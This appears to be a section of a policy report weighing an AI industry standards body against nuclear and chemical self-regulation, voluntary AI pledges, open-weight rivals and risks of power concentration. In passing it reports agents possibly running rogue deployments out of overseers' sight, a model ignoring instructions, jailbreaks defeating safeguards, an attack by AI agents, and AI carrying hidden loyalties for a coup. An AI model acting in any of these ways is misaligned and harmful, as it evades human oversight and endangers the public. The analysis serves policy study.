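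In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming. By mid-September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed such a law and it also limited the pace of development, the labs could slow down together without an agreement or an exemption.

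## What industry bodies and earlier AI pledges have achieved

Competition law already lets labs set up a body that inspects them, but that body might not discipline a lab that failed an inspection. American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers both began regulating themselves after serious accidents. The nuclear programme probably made its members safer, while the chemical programme seems to have done little to reduce its members' pollution in its early years. AI companies have a shorter record, mainly safety pledges they made in 2023 and 2024.

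### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but utilities cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built plants. By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members feared that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees called the result a surprising success for self-regulation.

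INPO inspects each nuclear site about once every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, described the inspections. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two reviewing its findings. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO paid its own staff about as much as the industry did, which made it easier to keep experts.

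INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), which summarises Rees's findings, calls this "management by embarrassment". Rees also found that INPO's board, though made up of industry executives, rarely overruled its staff.

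The operators' mutual insurance company also charged less to insure sites with good grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then used its power to order the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

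Safety indicators improved greatly over INPO's first 30 years. In the early 1980s, a typical plant shut down automatically seven times a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated at full power. By 2010, the typical plant had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced more than 91%, and workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. INPO's chief executive gave these figures in testimony to the oil spill commission. They do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and there were no non-member plants for comparison.

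INPO did not prevent every serious failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through part of the reactor's steel lid. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have sometimes accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting plants too leniently.

The public cannot easily judge these criticisms, because INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. INPO argues that plant staff speak more openly when the reports are confidential. In 1985, a review that the industry had commissioned recommended naming the best and worst plants. The industry accepted all the recommendations except that one.

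### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, required its members to adopt the Responsible Care programme. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

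The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. One code, for example, required them to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

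King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Federal law required plants to report their toxic chemical releases, so the researchers had data on members and non-members from before and after the programme began.

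They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of one of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one, such as isopropyl alcohol. For each plant, they estimated the emissions expected from its size and branch of the industry, then compared this estimate with its actual emissions. They averaged the results across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and looked at how the firm's score changed from year to year.

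Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record. That comparison was a weak test, since it could only detect an effect in firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but they found no evidence that it had sped it up.

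The comparison with non-members was essential because the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. An association that looked only at its own members might have thought its programme was a great success.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that could explain a result like this. In adverse selection, companies with bad records join because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. In moral hazard, members stop trying once they have joined. In free riding, companies benefit from the industry's better reputation but leave the work to others.

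The industry replied that the programme had changed. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), by 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox's results therefore apply to Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s.

### What separated the two

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not compete with it. They also noted that nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry. The two cases suggest six conditions for an effective industry body, which the table applies to frontier AI as of early December 2026.

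| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect every member | Yes | No | Only some labs, on terms each lab negotiates |
| Members receive comparable grades | Yes | No | No |
| A bad grade costs money | Yes, through insurance | No | No |
| A regulator can step in when the body fails | Yes | No regulator enforced the codes | Not yet at federal level |
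| Members compete little with one another | Yes | No | No |
| The body does not lobby for its members | Yes | No | Not yet clear |

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most, but a third suggests that the regulator is important. Electric utilities, the kind of company that founded INPO, had a voluntary plan for managing toxic ash from coal plants, and the federal environmental regulator refrained from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The National Commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

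### How far frontier AI meets the conditions

AI companies have made the most progress on inspection. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. On loss of control, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

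INPO borrows inspectors from its members, but an AI body could not easily do the same, because an engineer from Mirel, one of the fictional developers, might learn how to build a better model while inspecting Halden. The National Commission reported a similar worry about trade secrets in the oil industry. An AI body would therefore need more permanent staff, but the labs could afford them. Paying 100 inspectors $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, or 0.2% of Halden's $20 billion revenue.

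Grading AI developers would be harder than grading nuclear plants. INPO could count automatic shutdowns and measure radiation. An AI body could count how often agents exceed their permissions, but only when the labs' monitors catch it. Nuclear plants also used a few known designs, whereas labs release new models so often that an inspection every two years would miss several generations.

Insurance could give a lab a reason to care about damage it cannot afford to pay for. Suppose Halden is worth $30 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but Halden's owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $300 million a year. An insurer responsible for the full amount would have to charge Halden more than $5 billion a year, and would have a strong interest in making it safer.

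Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover their catastrophic risks, but he does not expect one to form unless government makes suitable insurance compulsory. He also warns that insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision more than offsets this. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund his research.

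The nuclear example is less helpful here because the operators' mutual insurer covers damage to their own plants, lost power and on-site decontamination. An AI insurer that covered only a lab's own losses would have little reason to care about most of the damage from an escaped model, which would fall on other people.

Limited competition is probably the hardest condition to meet. Government regulation limited competition between utilities, so they could lend staff to a badly run plant without helping a rival take their customers. If an AI body held back Mirel's next model, Halden might win Mirel's customers, so Halden would have less reason to help Mirel fix the problem and more reason to want the body to be strict.

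The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could easily meet one condition by forbidding it to lobby. INPO is not allowed to advocate for nuclear power. The chemical association, by contrast, was started to protect manufacturers from harmful regulation. The National Commission thought the main oil industry association was unsuitable for policing safety because it had long lobbied against stricter rules.

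Even a well-designed body might take too long to become effective. INPO's chief executive testified that some members did not respond to its findings in its first five years, after which it introduced numerical grades and harsher reports. The National Commission dated INPO's real authority from the Peach Bottom dismissals in 1988, nine years after INPO's founding. An AI body that started in early 2027 and developed at the same speed would have comparable authority in 2036, but Amodei forecast a highly destructive swarm of agents for 2027.

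### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights from theft. The commitments included no penalties and no system for checking compliance.

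*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

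The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored 13%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The paper gives two averages, 17% and 23%, which differ by whether Palantir, a data analysis company, scores 0% or 100%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but many got full marks only because they made no models that produced sound or images.

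One of the questions most relevant to loss of control was whether companies tested for every danger on a list that included models copying themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they did. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. This gap may be weak evidence of the Forum's influence, because all six members were also among the first companies to sign the commitments, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited what they were promising. More open companies seem to have joined the Forum, whereas more polluting firms joined Responsible Care, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead in both cases.

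A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have good security that it does not describe in public. A company may also score well without behaving well overall. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. They recommended that companies report publicly, six months after making a pledge, on what they had done to keep it.

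### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They were supposed to define the risks they would not accept before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

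Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 of the 20 signatories with policies by December 2025. According to an undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight, including the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had published no safety framework. In the same list, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

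All 12 policies describe safeguards for releasing a model, some form of oversight, and how the company will update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. They differ more on when to stop:

- Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.
- Nine give conditions for halting a model's deployment.
- Eight give conditions for halting its development.

The four policies with no conditions for halting development, from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, left out part of what the companies had promised in Seoul. METR made its count before February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

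The policies cover misuse more thoroughly than loss of control. Only Google DeepMind's, Naver's and xAI's list loss of control or misalignment as a separate danger. Another five, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, cover automated AI research or models acting autonomously, which could lead to a loss of control. Meta's and G42's cover only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

Counting policies shows whether companies published what they promised, but not whether they follow it. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring compliance by looking for evidence of what companies had done, but they relied on the companies' own accounts. Neither study measures whether the pledges made AI safer. METR's finding about rogue deployments does concern risk. All four companies it assessed had published policies, so the policies had not removed the danger, though the danger might have been greater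 without them.

Testing AI safety policies as well as King and Lenox tested Responsible Care would require incident data from companies with and without such policies, preferably from before and after they adopted them. King and Lenox had such data because the law required chemical plants to report emissions whether or not they had joined the program. An AI standards body could require similar reports from its members, but it would need a government's help or non-members' cooperation to get comparable figures from non-members.

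### Whether pledges shaped later law

Supporters of voluntary pledges can reply that even a poorly kept pledge may be useful, because legislators can later make it compulsory. The best AI example is Senate Bill 53, the 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These frameworks are very similar to the companies' voluntary policies, except that the law now requires each developer to comply with its own framework.

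Similarly, signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk levels based on what models can do, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

The similarity does not prove that the pledges caused the laws. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a similar case in the chemical industry. Responsible Care had much in common with the accident prevention rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act, but the industry was developing the programme while Congress was debating those rules. Public alarm about accidents could have led to both. The case that pledges influenced legislation is stronger in AI, because the companies' policies came before the laws.

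If legislators did copy the pledges, they also copied one of the pledges' main weaknesses. California requires developers to follow their own frameworks but largely lets them choose the thresholds, so a company could probably comply by setting a lenient threshold and keeping to it.

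## Developers outside the agreement, and the misuse of AI

INPO never had to deal with outsiders, because every American nuclear utility belonged to it and reactors can't be copied and downloaded the way AI models can. An AI standards body would have much less control. Even if the founders of the planned Standards Authority followed all its rules for frontier models, other companies could publish models almost as capable as theirs. How much this would matter depends on the risk.

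### Why membership matters more for misuse

Suppose Halden, Mirel and Tarn, the fictional developers from the earlier examples, each refuse 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Pell, the fictional start-up, then publishes an open-weight model that is as good at hacking as theirs, and users soon learn to remove its safeguards. Criminals can then download Pell's model instead. Protection against a crime is therefore only as good as the weakest safeguards on any model capable of helping with it. If Pell's model could write fraudulent emails but not break into a bank's computers, the members' safeguards would still protect the bank until Pell released a model that could.

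Loss of control is different because a criminal whom Halden turns away can go to Pell, but preventing an escape at Halden doesn't cause one at Pell. Suppose six developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of a serious loss of control. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 11%. If five of them cut their own risk to 0.2% and the sixth does nothing, that chance falls to about 3%.

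Restraint by the leaders also delays the most dangerous systems. If only the members could build a model that automates AI research, and they all held back, nobody would have one until an outsider reached the same level. Safety would then depend heavily on the outsider's precautions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

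### How far behind the outsiders are

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December it was 93 days behind the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. Raschka measured the gap from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched Kimi's score on an index of many tests. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

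By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity, as the table shows. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Gap on cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
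| Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time between the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June and the publication of Kimi's weights in November. The two models performed about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July, when it was already shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index they use come from only a few tests.

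The real lead may be longer than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that labs may reach a given score earlier with models they have not released. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to public tests. Six months is therefore a reasonable assumption for cyber capabilities, but an agreement that needed exactly six months would be risky.

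### What six months can buy

Anthropic has already tried using a lead of this kind to protect people from misuse. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a similar model.

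*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on earlier open-weight models hardly impeded its tests.

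Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. Suppose Halden, Mirel and Tarn have a model that is very good at hacking and release it only to defenders, who use it to find 3,000 flaws a month for four months. Suppose also that developers outside the agreement are six months behind.

- If it takes two months to repair a flaw and get the repair onto users' computers, all 12,000 flaws are closed when the outsiders' model arrives.
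- If it takes four months, only the 6,000 flaws found in the first two months are closed.
- If it takes four months and the outsiders turn out to be only four months behind, none are closed.

The agreement only provides time to repair software flaws, and much of that work has to happen at companies outside it. Software makers must write and test the repairs, and their customers must install them. The members can help by giving the makers of the most widely used software early access to their models, and by using the models to write repairs as well as find flaws.

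Repairs can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before it sends them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could work out from these fixes how to attack browsers that had not yet received them. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Software makers should therefore use the six months to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, because the delay becomes much more dangerous once such a model is public.

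Some organisations will probably still be unprepared for AI-assisted attacks. Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that these attacks are a particular threat to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences and outdated procedures (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

In late October, software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He noted reports that emergency security teams were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working. We cannot judge how well Glasswing worked from the disclosures alone, because a successful search for flaws would also lead to many disclosures. Some of the flaws might have done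 far more damage if attackers had found them first.

Six months would help less with loss of control, since Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research. The members could still use the time to test whether their monitoring works on a more capable model. They would then have to publish their findings, because an outsider that reached the same level would otherwise face the same danger less prepared.

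### How slowing down shortens the lead

Suppose developers outside the agreement are six months behind its members, and both groups improve at the same speed. If the members agree to halve their speed and the outsiders carry on as before, the outsiders gain half a month every month and draw level after a year. If the members stop completely, the outsiders draw level after six months.

The members might not notice this at first if they measured the lag in days, as Raschka does. For six months, the outsiders would only reach levels the members had passed before slowing down, so the lag would stay at six months. It would then shrink by a month every month until it disappeared. The gap in test scores would start shrinking immediately, so it would give a better warning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports both measures. In May 2026, the average gap since January was four months, or 8 points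 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The outsiders might also slow down if they rely on distillation to copy the members' models. If half of the outsiders' progress came from copying the members, halving the members' speed would cut the outsiders' speed by a quarter, and they would need two years to catch up. Distillation is also bad for safety because it transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, as Meserole told Congress.

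It is hard to know how much outsiders depend on distillation. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved the model after American labs had strengthened their defences. This is reasonable evidence that Moonshot can make progress without much distillation, but it does not show how much distillation helped earlier Chinese models.

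Withholding a finished model may preserve the members' lead better than slowing down, since outsiders cannot distil a model without access to it. Slowing down gives members more time before they build a dangerous system, but it also lets outsiders narrow the gap. Amodei presents this as a benefit to smaller competitors, but it also means the members' restraint would stop making a difference sooner.

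### What members can do about misuse

Members can make it harder for criminals to use the most capable models by helping one another find weaknesses. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. It covers three kinds, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
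- **Threats**, such as people trying to break into models or manipulate them, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the ability to act autonomously.

The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may use what they learn only to make AI safer and more secure, for example by improving their tests or safeguards. This limit makes it easier to share information with a competitor, and competition law generally permits such exchanges.

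The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum later wrote that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. This is plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. But the Forum is describing its own programme, and Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of how it worked were public.

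The threats the agreement describes are attacks on the models, so it might also not cover a customer whom Halden bans for writing ransomware. If Halden cannot warn Mirel, the customer can open an account there the next day. It would help if all members used the same customer checks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. An industry standard could require every member to register organisations in this way and to verify what they do.

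Safeguards that are too strict can drive away the people they should protect. The safeguards on American frontier models stopped them from helping Hugging Face investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. A common standard should therefore give defenders a quick way to get access during an emergency, or they will have good reason to prefer models from companies that ignore the standard.

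Z.ai makes a broader version of this complaint. Baptista and Chen report that it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers. So open-weight models help defenders, but they also help attackers, and a company that publishes its weights cannot limit their use to defenders.

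### What an agreement can ask of outsiders

Some developers already take precautions without joining an American agreement. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios. Moonshot went further in one respect. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights.

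These precautions had limited effect. Two weeks is far too short for most of the repairs in the example, and Kimi still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights. AISI explains that someone who has the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that monitoring and banning users work only if the developer controls access.

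An industry body could still ask open-weight publishers to delay release for longer. It might propose that any model above a certain score on cyber tests go to defenders 90 days before its weights become public. In return, it could warn publishers about dangerous capabilities and help them with safety tests. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. If these included Chinese companies, it would also have to follow export control law, and Meserole wants clearer government guidance on that law.

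The body would first have to persuade some of its own likely members to accept a rule like Alaga and Schuett's against releasing frontier weights. Amazon belongs to the Forum but publishes Ergo's weights, and the Forum's agreement, as described, does not prevent this. A company that rents out computers may see little reason to accept such a rule, since freely available models can bring it customers.

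Meta and xAI are not founders of the Standards Authority, but they could follow its published standards without joining, and customers could ask them to. Both companies signed the White House accord, so the promised meetings give the founders a chance to persuade them. Meta and xAI would probably be more willing to adopt rules they had helped write.

### What only governments can do

An industry body can offer outsiders information and criticise them, but it cannot forbid anyone from publishing a model. A government can require a licence, impose fines or order a company within its borders to stop. It can also restrict exports of chips and negotiate with other governments.

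Anybody can test an open-weight model after its release, so governments can assess an outside developer's model without the developer's consent. CAISI, the American government's AI standards centre, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after the model's release and found the model's safeguards and security mixed. CAISI and AISI later tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 together, according to Aspen Digital. Defenders can learn from such tests what to prepare for, but the tests come too late to prevent the release and cannot show what the company is training next.

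*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons why researchers recommend agreements between countries. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will probably need international cooperation. Harm from AI crosses borders. Countries that compete with one another may also neglect safety, just as companies may. The paper proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of models above a computing threshold. A network of national safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

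The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they have agreed on nothing so specific, and their talks do not yet require Z.ai or Moonshot to do anything. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China, in its account, said AI should remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. An incident channel could be useful if an AI system escaped and spread across borders, since each government might otherwise suspect the other of an attack.

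Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the international cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The talks since then have shown that the two governments will at least discuss AI, but they would find it much harder to agree on binding limits for their own companies.

Even a successful agreement with China would not stop American developers from publishing model weights, so Congress would have to address that. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights but Amazon did not, the lag on Raschka's measure would eventually rise from about three months to about six.

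### Whether computing power gives members control

Supporters of an industry agreement can reply that outsiders depend on resources that the members and their allies control. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that American companies had the most chips and data (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). These figures cover whole countries, so members of an agreement would hold less than 72%.

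This large advantage has not given American companies a long lead. Bogaart and colleagues also report that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, China's total would take a little over two years to reach the current American total. Yet China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, learn from American models or rent computers abroad.

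A developer can also add dangerous abilities without training a new base model. According to Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Z.ai says its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", which suggests that even Z.ai could not have told a supplier in advance how dangerous the model would be.

Members can influence outside developers as suppliers. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, sells chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power. They could refuse to supply a developer that rejected basic safety standards, though a joint refusal might break competition law. Nvidia would also lose sales, and a developer with another supplier could carry on. Customers also have some influence if they insist on certified models.

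None of this would stop a criminal who already had a copy of GLM-5.3. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but using one in an attack takes far less. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, and AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Criminals do not care about certification, and no supplier can cut off every small customer who might be running a downloaded model.

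Restricting access to chips is more useful against loss of control over AI. A company that wanted AI systems to do most of its research would need enough chips to run a very large number of them and to train new models. Suppliers could notice such a customer, and refusing to serve it would probably slow it down considerably. The agreement's members would still have the largest concentration of that computing power, so the agreement would have to limit their own use of it before they could credibly ask suppliers to refuse anyone else.

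## Harms to people who have no part in the agreement

If every AI developer joined an agreement and kept its rules, no outside developer could undermine it. But the agreement might still do nothing for a clerk who loses her job to an AI system, or for people whose government uses one to watch them. These harms can come from products that work as their makers intended.

An agreement between competitors works best when each of them wants everyone to stop doing something but would be at a disadvantage if it stopped alone. Loss of control is partly a problem of this kind, because a system that escapes endangers its developer too. Job losses are different. If Halden, Mirel and Tarn, the fictional developers from the earlier examples, all stopped selling systems that replace office workers, all three would lose sales and none would be any safer. All three share an interest in continuing to sell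 these systems, and a body that represents them will tend to protect that interest.

Developers sometimes give up money to protect other people, because many of their staff care about the effects of their work and executives worry about bad publicity and new laws. These motives can support a rule that costs developers little, but they would have to be very strong to support one that cut off a large source of revenue.

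### Concentration of power

*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman described two ways AI progress could go very badly. People could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. Altman wanted a "narrow middle path" between the two.

Protecting people from the misuse of AI can increase the danger from concentrated power, and vice versa. If only a few companies control the most capable models, criminals have more trouble getting them, but everyone else depends on those companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier.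 In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough resources to compete, not openness at all costs.

The most extreme concentration of power would be a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. AI could make coups easier by replacing the soldiers and officials whose help coup leaders have needed. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, but they wanted safeguards in place before it could. The table lists the three dangers they describe and some of what they ask developers to do.

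| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | A president replaces soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only the president | Train models to follow the law, and restrict their use in contracts with governments |
| AI secretly loyal to one person | A chief executive has AI systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which pass it on until it reaches military systems | Audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, with security that senior executives cannot get round |
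| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few people use it to plan strategy, spread propaganda or hack military systems | Share capabilities with several independent groups, and disclose how the company uses its computing power |

Developers have a better reason to agree on these measures than on most others in this section, because a coup by one of them would threaten the rest. Halden's chief executive may trust herself with enormous power but probably does not trust Mirel's chief executive with it. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders gain from rules that stop anyone from doing it. Mirel would therefore have good reason to insist on thorough audits of Halden's models. Even imperfect audits would help, because some people would try to seize power only if they happened to get an easy chance.

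This reasoning is strongest before any developer gets far ahead. Once Halden has a large lead, its chief executive knows that Halden would benefit from weaker rules. The agreement also protects the members from one another more than it protects the public from the members as a group. Even if six labs audited one another perfectly, they could together control technology that every government and business needed.

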